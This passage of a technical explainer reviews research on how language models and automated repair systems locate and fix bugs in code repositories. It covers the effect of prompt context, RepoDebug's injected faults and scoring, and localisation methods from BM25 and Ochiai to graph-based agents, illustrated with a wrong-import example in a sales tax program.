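- Lines: no marking, the changed lines, those plus up to ten lines on either side, those plus lines connected to them by the program's logic, or those plus a model's suggestions.

The three ways of including files, four ways of marking functions and five ways of marking lines give 60 designs, and a 61st design had no code. Testing all 61 on the 500 tasks took 30,500 repair attempts.

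The table groups the results by which files the prompt included. Each row with code shows the average over 20 designs. Models read text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

| Files in the prompt | Average number of files | Average tokens in those files | Tasks resolved, lowest to highest | Average resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Gold files only | 1.25 | 12,131 | 280–301 | 58.2% |
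| Gold files and import-linked files | 18.12 | 96,237 | 276–304 | 59.1% |
| Gold files and model-chosen files | 8.54 | 58,273 | 292–317 | 60.9% |

Most tasks had only one gold file, so GPT-5-mini could repair more than half of the bugs when given roughly one file, an issue report and confirmation that this was the file to change. For these bugs, at least, missing information did not prevent repair.

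Adding model-chosen files raised the average by less than three percentage points, but the gain was consistent. Prompts with these files did better than prompts with only the gold files in 19 of 20 matched comparisons. They also did better than prompts with import-linked files in 17 of 20, while using fewer tokens. All the comparisons used the same 500 tasks and the same model, so they are not independent.

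The prompt for the model that chose the extra files also included the gold files and the exact functions and lines that the developers had changed, information that a real repair system would lack. The study therefore tests what helps a model repair a fault after someone has located it, and provides little evidence about how to locate one.

When the prompt contained only the gold files, marking functions and classes raised the number of tasks solved by up to 20. Also marking their callers and the functions they call was less useful, and beat marking the changed functions alone in only four of 15 comparisons. Marking the exact lines made almost no difference on average. Adding ten lines on either side reduced the number of tasks solved by about three out of 500, which could be chance in any single comparison.

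The best design combined model-chosen files and functions with the exact lines to change. It resolved 317 tasks (63.4%), compared with 299 when the prompt had only the gold files, with the changed functions and lines marked.

### Bugs that need a second file

A small average gain can hide a large benefit for particular bugs. Sepidband and colleagues identify a class of bugs with "cross-component dependencies", where the correct fix depends on code elsewhere in the project. Their example is Django's `in_bulk()` function, which looks up many database records at once using a field whose values are unique. The function wrongly rejected some fields that were unique because of a separate database rule.

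With only the faulty file, GPT-5-mini wrote its own check for uniqueness, which didn't match Django's definition. When it also had the files linked by imports, it found Django's existing list of the relevant rules, `total_unique_constraints`, and used it to write a correct patch. That patch changed only the faulty file, but the model needed another file to write it.

Wider context also helped with a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, where a simplification step sometimes crashed. Given only the faulty file, GPT-5-mini deleted the step, which stopped the crash but broke other calculations. With related files also in the prompt, it kept the step and handled the case that caused the crash. The study describes examples of these bugs but doesn't estimate how common they are.

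*BenchChecker* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Of 25 bugs that models failed to repair, and whose patches they had not seen, 15 required changes to several files. Of 61 bugs that models repaired, only 12 required this. But none of the 25 unrepaired bugs had an issue report that suggested a solution, so the number of files may not be the main reason the models failed.

### When extra code makes things worse

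Sepidband and colleagues also found bugs that GPT-5-mini repaired with a narrow prompt but not with a wider one. In one SymPy task, the function `Mod.eval` failed to handle an error from another part of the library. The model fixed `Mod.eval` when given the import-linked files, but when given the model-chosen files, it instead edited `polytools.py`, which appeared only in that prompt, and changed how the library raised errors.

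In another task, SymPy ignored the third coordinate when measuring the distance between a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional point. The narrow prompt led to a correct patch, which set the missing coordinate to zero. When the prompt also pointed to SymPy's separate classes for two- and three-dimensional points, the model treated mixing them as an error and made the program reject the calculation. In a Django task, extra files led the model to rewrite a larger block than necessary and get the indentation wrong.

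Very long prompts may also make faults harder to repair. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave models 64,000 tokens of code that included every file the fix had to change. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved seven and GPT-5-nano resolved none. As an agent, GPT-5-nano resolved 31 of the same tasks, usually with fewer than 30,000 tokens of accumulated text.

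The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the agent could also run commands and correct its mistakes. Many of the one-shot patches failed because they had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist. In Sepidband and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini resolved about 59% of tasks when given import-linked files, in prompts that were often about as long. GPT-5-mini is larger than GPT-5-nano, its prompts identified the files to change, and it could write patches as search-and-replace instructions, which need no line numbers. Long prompts were less of a problem under those conditions.

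The effect of adding surrounding code also varies between models of the same size. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested how accurately models predict the output of code when the surrounding code increases from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 40.3% for Qwen-2.5-14B, but fell from 40.4% to 37.8% for the version of that model trained specially on code. It also fell slightly for the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

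Giving a model the other functions that a security flaw depends on does not reliably help it detect the flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found no consistent improvement from including related functions, and GPT-4.1 Mini became substantially less accurate. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) also found that simply adding context did not solve the problem, even though its examples could not be judged from one function.

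Letting a model choose what to look up may work better. Li and colleagues trained a small model to query a code graph, a map of how the parts of a program connect. They tested it on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both functions correctly. It got 37.8% of pairs right, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and the 25% expected from coin tosses. The last stage of training raised its score by 11.4 points and cut the average number of lookups from 7.6 to 4.3.

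## How did models do on deliberately broken imports?

RepoDebug, the collection of deliberately broken code that the earlier Java example came from, includes the category "wrong import statement". Liu and colleagues published it in November 2025 with results for ten language models. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the right line for only 11.69% of the faults in the group that includes wrong imports. Much of the difficulty probably came from the design of the test, so this score is not strong evidence that models can't locate such faults.

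### How the faults got into the code

Liu and colleagues took code from 63 GitHub projects in eight languages: C, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Rust. They chose projects created after 1 January 2022 to reduce the chance that models had seen the code in training. They kept 17 projects for testing and put the other 46 in a training set.

The results rest on much less code than the number of test cases suggests. The 5,438 cases use only 115 files, so each file appears 47 times on average, with different faults. One Java library for WhatsApp supplied 44 of the files, and Java makes up 40% of the cases.

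A program inserted the faults. It first used a tool called Tree-sitter to turn each file into a syntax tree, which labels every piece of the text (as a call, an import, a function name and so on) and records its position. In one example, the program searched a Python file for function calls, found five calls to `NewType`, and replaced the name in the first:

```
before:   Channel = NewType("Channel", str)
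after:    Channel = Literal("Channel", str)
```

To create a wrong import, the program changed the name of a module, class or function in an import line. The answer key is exact because the changed line is known.

There are 22 kinds of fault in four groups:

| Group | Kinds | Share of cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 9 | 53.4% | Missing comma or bracket, `==` in place of `=` |
| Reference | 5 | 24.4% | Wrong name in an import, call to the wrong function or class, wrong return value |
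| Logic | 5 | 6.1% | Division by zero, reversed condition |
| Multiple | 3 | 16.1% | Two, three or four faults in one file |

Outside the last group, each fault affects a single line.

### What the models saw

The prompt contained one broken file, the list of 22 kinds of fault, and instructions for answering. The model had to choose the kind of fault from the list, give its line number, and write the corrected line. It had no other files, no error message, no bug report and no tools.

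The benchmark shows the model only one file, although Liu and colleagues describe it as repository-level. The model therefore lacked the evidence it needed when only another file could show that an import was wrong, as with the bakery and the clinic.

The prompt also asked whether the file contained a fault, but every test case did, so a model that always answered yes would never be wrong. The results therefore include no false-alarm rate, which can be high. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs, and they rejected about 22% of the correct ones.

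### How the answers were scored

For each case, let T be the true kind of fault and T\* the kind the model chose. Let L be the set of faulty lines and L\* the set of lines the model named. The main scores are:

```
Type accuracy:        1 if T* = T, otherwise 0
One location (OBL):   1 if L and L* share at least one line, otherwise 0
All locations (ABL):  1 if L* contains every line in L, otherwise 0

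Edit similarity:      (1/|L|) × the sum, over lines k in both L and L*, of
                      similarity(original line k, model's line k)

Exact match:          (1/|L|) × the number of lines k in both L and L*
                      that the model restored exactly
```

Here |L| is the number of faulty lines, and similarity measures how alike two pieces of text are. The benchmark averages each score over all its cases.

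Suppose a file has faults on lines 3 and 20, and a model names lines 3 and 21 but writes the correct text for both faults. It scores 1 for locating one fault, 0 for locating all faults, and one half for exact match. The repair for line 20 earns nothing because the model gave the wrong line number.

Neither location score penalises extra lines, so a model that listed every line in the file would get 100% on both. This may explain why DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a small model, located 7.32% of reference errors, slightly more than GPT-4o, but restored only 0.08% of the lines exactly. Liu and colleagues observed that models often reported more faults than a file contained, but they don't say how many lines each model listed.

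### Results by kind of fault

The table shows the three strongest models on files with one fault. With only one faulty line, the two location scores are the same.

| Group | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: kind named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: line located | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: exact repair | GPT-4o: line located | DeepSeek R1: line located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 54.15% | 11.16% | 9.51% | 5.03% | 5.86% |
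| Reference | 39.89% | 11.69% | 8.97% | 7.24% | 4.68% |
| Logic | 51.20% | 6.89% | 4.49% | 0.90% | 2.99% |

Reference errors were no harder to locate than syntax errors such as missing commas and brackets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet located reference errors half a percentage point more often, but with about 1,325 reference errors and 2,900 syntax errors, that gap could easily be chance. Five of the ten models located reference errors more often than syntax errors, and the other five less often. All ten located reference errors more often than logic errors, though some did so by a tiny margin.

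All ten models were less accurate at naming the type of error for reference errors than for syntax errors. This may be partly because the categories overlap. RepoDebug classifies the change from `NewType` to `Literal` as a wrong function call, but a model could reasonably call it a wrong class.

Liu and colleagues report no separate score for imports, and the score for all reference errors, the group that includes them, doesn't show how well models did on imports alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet located about 155 reference errors. If a fifth of the group, or 265 cases, were wrong imports, it could have located anywhere from none to 58% of them.

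With several faults in a file, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one faulty line in 24.80% of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra faults stimulate a model's ability to locate one of them. A simpler explanation is that there are more faulty lines to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet located 11% of single faults, so if it had the same independent chance with each fault, it would find at least one of four in 1 − 0.89⁴ = 37% of cases. It actually did so in 28.69%. It almost never found every fault, with an all-locations score of 0.11% for this group.

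### The Java import

The earlier Java example comes from Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a library for building AI applications. These are the relevant lines, with the start of each package name left out and the capital letters made consistent:

```
before:      import data.vectorstorage.VectorStoreRecordCollection;
after:       import data.vectorstorage.VolatileVectorStoreRecordCollectionOptions;

unchanged:   import data.VolatileVectorStoreRecordCollectionOptions;
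```

The unchanged line, two lines below the fault, imports a class with the same name from a different package, `data` instead of `data.vectorstorage`. Java doesn't let a file import two different classes under one name, so a careful reader could see that something was wrong without opening another file.

Liu and colleagues argue that such a fault is hard to locate because its effects spread to other files. A broken class can stop the rest of a Java project from building, and such effects make the search harder when someone has to trace a failure in one file back to a fault in another. But in RepoDebug, the model started with the faulty file and never saw a failure anywhere else.

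The scores don't support the argument either. If faults were harder to locate when their effects spread to other files, models should have scored lower on the group that includes broken imports than on syntax errors, but they didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the group also includes wrong return values and parameters, whose effects may stay within one file. A separate score for imports would be more informative, especially if it separated imports that other files depended on from the rest.

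### Right fix, wrong line

Claude 3.5 Sonnet located only 11% of syntax errors, which is surprising because a missing bracket is visible in the file. It named the correct kind of syntax error 54% of the time, so in at least 43% of cases it got the kind right but gave the wrong line. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses from the list. But the prompt template shows no line numbers beside the code, so the model probably had to count lines and may often have miscounted.

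In one example, GPT-4o wrote the correct text for a faulty line in a Rust file but placed it on line 485 instead of line 270, so the answer scored zero for both location and repair.

The same thing happened in a Python file of fewer than 80 lines, where GPT-4o copied the text of line 28 into its answer but labelled it line 20. Liu and colleagues note that models were generally better at writing plausible fixes than at stating where the fault was, but they don't report how often a correct fix had the wrong line number. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the low location score comes from miscounting lines.

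Miscounting should matter more in long files, and the results by language fit this. Some files in the table have several faults, so "line located" means the model gave at least one correct line.

| Language | Average lines per file | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: kind named | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: line located |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 76 | 37.00% | 22.00% |
| Ruby | 83 | 33.63% | 16.37% |
| Java | 108 | 55.78% | 16.63% |
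| Go | 160 | 40.34% | 9.66% |
| JavaScript | 188 | 43.22% | 18.68% |
| Rust | 355 | 27.23% | 8.09% |
| Python | 412 | 36.77% | 8.17% |
| C | 517 | 26.42% | 5.03% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores for C and Rust to those languages being harder and less common in the training data. That doesn't explain why Python, which is simple and common, scores close to Rust. Python's files are about as long as Rust's. C and C# have only two test files each, so their scores could reflect quirks of those files.

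Claude 3.5 Sonnet located 20.66% of faults in files of up to 500 tokens, but only 13.47% in files of up to 10,000 tokens. Its accuracy at naming the kind of fault fell proportionally less, from 51.48% to 43.07%. The larger group seems to include the short files too, so the drop for long files alone was probably bigger. Long files also give a model more code to misread, and the results can't separate that from miscounting.

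Import lines usually come near the top of a file, where lines are easy to count. If miscounting caused much of the problem, the models may have done better on imports than on the rest of the reference group.

Running the code would have helped with most of the faults. When Liu and colleagues ran their broken files, only about 5% compiled without failing immediately. For the rest, a programmer would normally have an error message, often with a line number. The models were tested without these messages, which current agents can get by running a command.

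### Newer models with the whole repository

The newest model in the RepoDebug experiment, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025. A more recent test, *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), gave agents whole repositories with injected bugs and let them run any command. The 22 repositories contained programs that train machine-learning models. A language model had added bugs to each one that either made the program crash or clearly lowered the trained model's score.

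The agents received no description of the bugs. A repair counted as full only if the program recovered at least 99% of its original score and still used the modules that had contained bugs. A second language model also had to confirm that the agent had fixed every bug instead of hiding its effects.

The benchmark has no separate score for imports. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of the 22 repositories with one injected bug, without being told where to look. Under the same conditions, the older Claude Sonnet 5 repaired 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired six.

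Fixing several bugs at once was much harder. Opus 5.5 fully repaired seven of the 22 repositories with five bugs and three of the 22 with ten. If it had an independent 95.5% chance of fixing each bug, it would have fully repaired about 63% of the ten-bug repositories, or 14. After its repairs, the programs in these repositories still recovered 92.2% of their original scores on average. The model often restored the score but left some bugs in place, perhaps because no visible problems remained.

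Wu and colleagues also looked for features of code that predict how well models do on eight public benchmarks. The size of the required fix, measured by the files, lines and separate places it changes, mattered most, with about three times the weight of dependencies between files in their formula. Eight benchmarks are too few to settle the question, but on this evidence a one-line import repair should be relatively easy even in a program with many connected files.

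### Are injected faults like real ones?

Injecting faults is easy and lets researchers know exactly what the faults are, but these faults may be easier to spot than those that arise during normal work. *RTLReviewBench* compared both kinds on the same hardware designs. The reviewing models missed 28 of 504 faults that language models had made while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 faults made by deliberately changing one operation. The code around a mistake made during writing fits that mistake, so it can look less out of place than a swapped operator.

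*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in software. The researchers asked an agent to add features to existing projects and collected the cases where it accidentally broke a test. GPT-5 fixed 53.4% of these bugs, compared with 77.5% of the bugs in SWE-smith, an earlier collection of injected bugs.

The accidental bugs also came from much larger changes, averaging 4.2 files versus 1.2 for SWE-smith, and the size of the changes may explain the gap. Bugs from human-written changes were not consistently harder than injected ones. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 63.5% of the bugs in one collection of human edits and 65.9% of those in SWE-smith.

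Injected faults can also misrepresent which kinds of bug matter in practice. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that developers had fixed in 20 projects. They then asked agents to look for bugs in the code from before the fixes, without any bug reports. The best run found 20.8% of the fixed bugs.

Most of the agents' other findings were also real bugs, but the mix of types differed from that of the bugs developers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of what the agents found and 10% of what developers fixed. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported format, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the developers' fixes. RepoDebug's logic errors are mostly mistakes in existing lines, which agents already tend to notice. It has no category for features that somebody forgot to write.

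Some newer benchmarks are designed to avoid easy faults. The instructions for creating bugs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) rule out typos, stray commas and variables used before they are defined. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to break working Python programs and produced 12,629 examples, partly to avoid overly simple bugs. By contrast, more than half of RepoDebug's cases are syntax errors, most of which a compiler or Python itself would catch before the program ran.

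RepoDebug's wrong imports also differ from those in project histories. They include no circular imports, the most common kind in Chen and Li's collection. The closest match in that collection is a group of 94 bugs, only 6.6% of the total, in which Python looked for or found the wrong module or name and developers changed what the file imported.

Real wrong imports also tend to have a different origin. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of bugs in software built around language models, attributes incorrect references to modules and classes mainly to reorganised code, moved files and inconsistent naming. In those cases, the import was often correct until somebody changed another file. This affects what a model can see, as the sales tax program shows:

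```
Injected fault:      from tax import net       # the program changed this line
                     total = gross(100)        # the old name is still here

Forgotten rename:    from tax import gross     # nobody changed this file
                     total = gross(100)        # tax.py now calls it add_tax
```

The injected fault leaves a contradiction in the file, because the code uses `gross` without importing it. When an injection changes only the imported name like this, a model can often find the fault from the importing file alone. If the program had changed the module name `tax` instead, the rest of the file would look normal. The forgotten rename also leaves no contradiction in the file, because the two lines still agree with each other, so a model would have to open `tax.py` or run the code to find it.

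## How do repair systems search a whole repository?

A large project may have thousands of files, and repair systems differ mainly in how they choose which to open. Some compare the words in the bug report with those in the code, some rank code by which tests run it, and some give a language model an outline or a map of the repository. Agents can also run commands and adjust their search as they go.

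The wrong import in the sales tax program is a useful test of these methods, because nothing crashes:

```
pricing.py:    from tax import net as total      # should be gross

Bug report:    Invoice total too low, tax missing
```

An item priced at 100 before tax comes to 83.33 on the invoice instead of 120.

### Matching words

The oldest approach treats the bug report as a search query. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines still use, scores each file by the words it shares with the report:

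```
score(file) = the sum, over words w in the report, of
              rarity(w) × count(w) × (k + 1) / (count(w) + k × (1 − b + b × length))

rarity(w)   = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))
```

Here count(w) is how often the word w occurs in the file, length is the file's length divided by the average file length, N is the number of files, and n is the number of files that contain w. Common settings are 1.2 for k and 0.75 for b.

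Rare words add the most to a file's score. In a repository of 3,010 files, which is the SWE-bench average, a word that occurs in five files has a rarity of 6.3, while one that occurs in half of them has a rarity of 0.7. Repeating a word adds less and less, so in a file of average length, ten uses add only about twice as much as one. Each match counts for less in a long file, because long files contain more words by chance.

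In the tax example, BM25 would rank `pricing.py` first because its only line happens to contain both "tax" and "total". The file would get the same score if it correctly imported `gross`, so the score reflects the file's topic and is not evidence of a mistake. `tax.py` would score zero because the word "tax" appears only in its file name. If the customer had written "you undercharged me", every file would score zero.

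Early repair systems chose files this way, according to *Bridging Bug Localization and Issue Fixing* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). It worked poorly. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared search methods on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and BM25 ranked the right file first in 38.7% of them.

They also tested four embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding search can connect "undercharged" with code about prices. The best of the four reached 52.6%, but an embedding also mostly reflects a file's subject, and `net` and `gross` have nearly the same one.

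Both figures are now out of date, and newer systems tend to use text search as one step among several. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) describes a localiser called RRL, in which an agent rewrites the bug report as BM25 queries and inspects the files they return.

### Ranking code by the tests that run it

If a project has failing tests, a tool can record which lines each test runs and look for lines that failing tests run more often than passing ones. Researchers call this spectrum-based fault localisation. A standard formula is Ochiai:

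```
score(line) = F / √(T × (F + P))
```

F is the number of failing tests that run the line, P is the number of passing tests that run it, and T is the total number of failing tests.

Suppose `invoice.py` also creates invoice numbers, and the project has ten tests. Four check the amount due on an order, and they fail. The other six pass. One of these checks that an empty order costs nothing, and five check invoice numbers.

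| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The import in `pricing.py` (the fault) | 4 | 6 | 4 / √(4 × 10) = 0.63 |
| The sum in `invoice.py` | 4 | 1 | 4 / √(4 × 5) = 0.89 |
| The calculation inside `net` in `tax.py` | 4 | 0 | 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1.00 |

The fault gets the lowest of the three scores because every test loads `pricing.py`, including the five that never calculate a price. The highest score goes to `net`, whose code is correct. That result might still be useful to a programmer, who could ask why an invoice calls `net` at all, but a system that just edited the top-ranked line would break working code.

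These numbers apply when each test starts a new Python process. If all ten tests share one process, Python runs the import only once, possibly before the first test begins. A tool that records which lines each test runs might then not count the import for any test and give it a score of zero.

Tests that stop early cause a similar problem. When a check fails, the rest of the test doesn't run, and *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) notes that code that only the skipped part would have reached gets a score of zero. In the extreme case, an import raises an error and no test in the file starts, so there is nothing to compare.

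When a program crashes, a tool can instead rank code by the stack trace. The function where the program crashed scores 1, the function that called it scores 1/2, the next scores 1/3, and so on. This ranks the faulty line first for a misspelt import, but for `net` the trace contains only the test.

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2023) compared four families of these methods on 135 real faults from 13 projects. Formulas like Ochiai were the most effective. Stack-trace ranking was by far the fastest but considerably less effective overall, though it can work well on some faults.

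The second-best family was mutation-based localisation, which makes small random changes to the code and checks how they affect the test results. In this example, changing the division in `net` to a multiplication would make it a copy of `gross`, and all four failing tests would pass. Unless some test checks `net` directly, the tool would wrongly give `tax.py` the highest possible score. Keeping the change would break every other use of `net`.

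All of this requires a failing test, and new bug reports usually don't include one. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write tests for the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. For 213 tasks, it produced a test that appeared to show the problem, but only 94 of those tests passed once the developers' own fix was applied. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones probably write better tests.

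### Narrowing from files to lines

Xia and colleagues wrote those tests for Agentless, a repair system that asks a language model a fixed series of questions. It finds the place to edit in three steps:

1. The model reads the bug report and a tree of the repository's folders and files, with no code, and lists suspicious files. An embedding search adds files whose code resembles the report, and Agentless keeps the top three.
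2. The model reads a skeleton of each file, which contains comments, variable declarations and the first lines of classes and functions, and picks the ones worth reading.
3. The model reads the full code of its picks and names the places to edit.

In the tax example, suppose the first step picks all three source files. The skeletons in the second step would look roughly like this:

```
tax.py:        RATE = 0.2
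               def gross(amount): ...
               def net(amount): ...
invoice.py:    def amount_due(prices): ...
pricing.py:    (nothing)
```

`pricing.py` defines nothing of its own, and the skeleton format leaves out imports, so the skeleton doesn't include the faulty line. In a longer file, the line might still end up in the model's input by chance, because Agentless adds ten lines of code on each side of a place it plans to edit.

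The first step did surprisingly well using only file names, listing the gold file in 78.7% of the 300 tasks, but this also shows how much such a system relies on informative path names. In 2024, Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent. That record is long out of date, but the design is still a common baseline, and researchers have kept improving it.

*RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) adds a reading stage. The model reads each candidate file separately and explains what the code does and how it might relate to the bug. In a second prompt, the model ranks the files using these explanations. The system then repeats both steps for the functions, classes and global variables in the top-ranked files.

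With Gemini 2.5 Pro, RGFL ranked a gold file first in 85.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 71.4% for Agentless. The share with a gold file in the top five stayed at 93.6%, because RGFL only reorders files that Agentless has already found. RGFL costs about $4.40 per issue, 3.7 times as much as Agentless. Ranking the explanations with an embedding model would be cheaper but is much less accurate. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the explanations, the embedding model ranked a gold file first in 60.8% of tasks, compared with 83.6% when Claude also did the ranking.

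RGFL has a better chance than Agentless of noticing the wrong import, because the model reads all of `pricing.py`. But it reads the file on its own, so it has to guess from the name what `net` does. When the model ranks the files, it could connect the two facts if one explanation mentions that `pricing.py` offers `net` as `total` and another mentions that `net` removes tax. The next stage then leaves out the import, because it is not a function, a class or an ordinary global variable.

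*BLAgent* combines embedding search with skeletons. It cuts the code into chunks at natural boundaries, such as the end of a function, and labels each chunk with its file path, so a report that mentions invoices can match `invoice.py` by name. A model then rewrites the bug report as two queries. One focuses on the functions and modules that may be involved, and the other describes what the program did and what it should have done. BLAgent scores each file by its best-matching chunk and merges the results of the two queries into a list of at most 15 candidate files.

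Next, an agent reads skeletons of the candidates and gives each file a score from 0 to 10. For the top five, BLAgent prepares a fuller view with the imports, all function headers, and the complete code of the functions that matched the search. In a final prompt, the model ranks those five. On SWE-bench Lite, the right file came first in 78.6% of tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, and in 86.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

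The fuller view would show `from tax import net as total`, but only if `pricing.py` reached that stage. The file's skeleton would be nearly empty, so the agent would have to score it on little more than its name. Getting onto the list of 15 candidates matters most. In all 14 tasks where BLAgent with Claude failed to find the right file, that file was not on the list.

### Following links between files

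A code graph maps the links in a repository, so it should help to find a wrong import, which is a link to the wrong place. A program builds the graph by parsing each file, recording the functions and classes defined there, and adding links for what the code contains, calls or imports.

The graphs differ in what they include. *RepoGraph* (Ouyang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes each node a line of code that defines or uses something, and links definitions to their uses. It uses import statements only to identify and discard calls to outside libraries. The average repository in its tests produced 1,419 nodes and 26,392 links, far too many for a prompt, so RepoGraph returns only the neighbourhood of a search term. One step out from the term gives about 12 nodes and 2,300 tokens, and two steps give 55 nodes and 10,500 tokens. With the two-step neighbourhood, Agentless repaired fewer issues than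 with no graph.

LocAgent, the localiser that Chen and colleagues built for their comparison, does have import links. Its nodes are folders, files, classes and functions, and an import link runs from a file to the function or class it imports. For the tax program, the graph would contain these links, among others:

```
tax.py       contains   gross, net
pricing.py   imports    net
invoice.py   contains   amount_due
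amount_due   calls      net      (only if the parser works out that total means net)
```

The second link is the fault. An agent can search this graph by keyword, read a node's code, or ask for everything within a given number of steps of it, choosing the direction and the kinds of link to follow. LocAgent prompts the model to trace how the fault could have led to the failure before answering. Starting from `amount_due`, the model could follow the call to `net` and then look for files that import `net`.

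The first part of that route may not exist, because `invoice.py` calls `total` and no function has that name. A parser that matches calls to definitions by name alone would find no match and leave the link out. The agent would then have to open `invoice.py` and follow the import itself.

*CoSIL* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids building the whole graph in advance. The model first names suspicious files from the folder tree. CoSIL then reads the import lines in those files, shows the model which other files they lead to, and lets it revise the list. The model then moves through the functions in the chosen files one at a time, for up to ten steps. At each step, CoSIL asks the model in a separate prompt whether the function is relevant. If it isn't, CoSIL doesn't explore the functions linked to it.

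If the model picked `invoice.py` because of its name, the import line would lead CoSIL to `pricing.py`. CoSIL would then have reached the right file, but it couldn't identify the exact fault because its final output lists only functions and classes.

Experiments that remove parts of these systems suggest the links help moderately. Without the import graph, CoSIL put a gold file first in 54.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, down from 60.7%. When LocAgent ran on a small model, removing its link-following tool lowered the share of tasks with all the right functions in the top ten from 71.5% to 66.1%. Removing keyword search lowered it to 53.3%. These results are for 2024 models, but they show that a graph is of limited use to a system that can't find a good place to start.

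Code graphs also miss links that don't exist until the program runs. Suppose the shop keeps the name of its tax function in a settings file:

```
pricing.py:   import importlib, settings
pricing.py:   module = importlib.import_module(settings.TAX_MODULE)    # "tax"
pricing.py:   total = getattr(module, settings.TAX_FUNCTION)           # "net"
```

This has the same effect as the wrong import, but a parser can't determine which file or function the two settings refer to. The graph would have no link from `pricing.py` to `tax.py`, and the fault would be in the settings. The graph would also lack links to plugins that a program discovers at startup.

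### Planning the search in advance

An agent that explores a graph calls the model again after every step, which can be expensive. Warrier, Sankaran and White (2026), in *CuraLoc*, tested whether a model could plan the whole search at once. Their system asks the main model for only three decisions:

1. Which files might define the faulty behaviour, take part in the failure, or be the right place to enforce a correction? CuraLoc merges the three lists and keeps up to 15 files.
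2. Which functions and classes should it read? The model sees a short description of each candidate, typically more than 300 in total, and picks about seven. For each one it also chooses what else to fetch: the functions that call it, the functions it calls, other methods of the same class, or related versions in parent and child classes.
3. Which of them need to change? An ordinary program fetches the code, and the model ranks up to ten answers.

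The table shows how often a system's first answer was correct on 454 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and how many tokens it used per task. RepoSearcher is an agent that alternates between reasoning and fetching code.

| System | GPT-5.2: correct first | GPT-5.2: tokens | GPT-6 Astra: correct first | GPT-6 Astra: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraLoc | 59.3% | 125,700 | 67.0% | 138,900 |
| RepoSearcher | 56.2% | 72,100 | 66.7% | 105,000 |
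| LocAgent | 53.8% | 1,292,700 | 63.2% | 95,300 |
| Agentless | 39.6% | Not available | 59.7% | 28,200 |

With GPT-5.2, CuraLoc was more accurate than LocAgent and used about a tenth of the tokens. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, most of the differences shrink. The gap between CuraLoc and Agentless falls from 20 percentage points to 7, and LocAgent becomes cheaper than CuraLoc. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from one run per system, so the one-task difference between CuraLoc and RepoSearcher is not evidence that either is better.

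The scores are also closer to the maximum than they look, because a single answer can't be fully correct when a fix changes several functions. That is the case for 119 of the 454 tasks. CuraLoc with GPT-6 Astra got 304 of the remaining 335 right, or 91%.

CuraLoc and LocAgent failed in different ways with GPT-5.2. When CuraLoc's ten answers left out code that had to change, it had never selected that code for reading in 94% of cases. LocAgent had read all the necessary code in at least 64% of its failures but left some of it out of its answer. Planning ahead saves money but prevents the model from following up on what it reads.

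CuraLoc could not report the wrong tax import, because it ranks functions, methods and classes, and `pricing.py` has none. Its published scores don't reflect this weakness because Warrier and colleagues left out tasks whose fix changed no existing function or class. Chen and colleagues did much the same for LocAgent, so both studies would have excluded a fix that only corrected an import line at the top of a file.

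### Letting an agent run the program

SWE-agent and OpenHands give a model a command line, an editor and search tools, and let it decide what to do next. Such an agent doesn't need a special method for imports, because it can ask Python directly. For the wrong tax total, two commands would be enough:

```
$ python -c "from invoice import amount_due; print(amount_due([100]))"
83.33

$ python -c "from invoice import total; print(total.__module__, total.__name__)"
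tax net
```

The first reproduces the failure. The second prints where the function called `total` comes from, even if many files have passed it along or renamed it. This also works for the version with the settings file, which a code graph would miss. The agent can then search the repository for `net`, open `pricing.py`, correct the import and rerun all ten tests.

The agent still needs a reason to check `total` and the correct result to compare it against. Here the bug report supplies both. Without the report or a test of the exact amount, the agent would have no evidence that anything was wrong.

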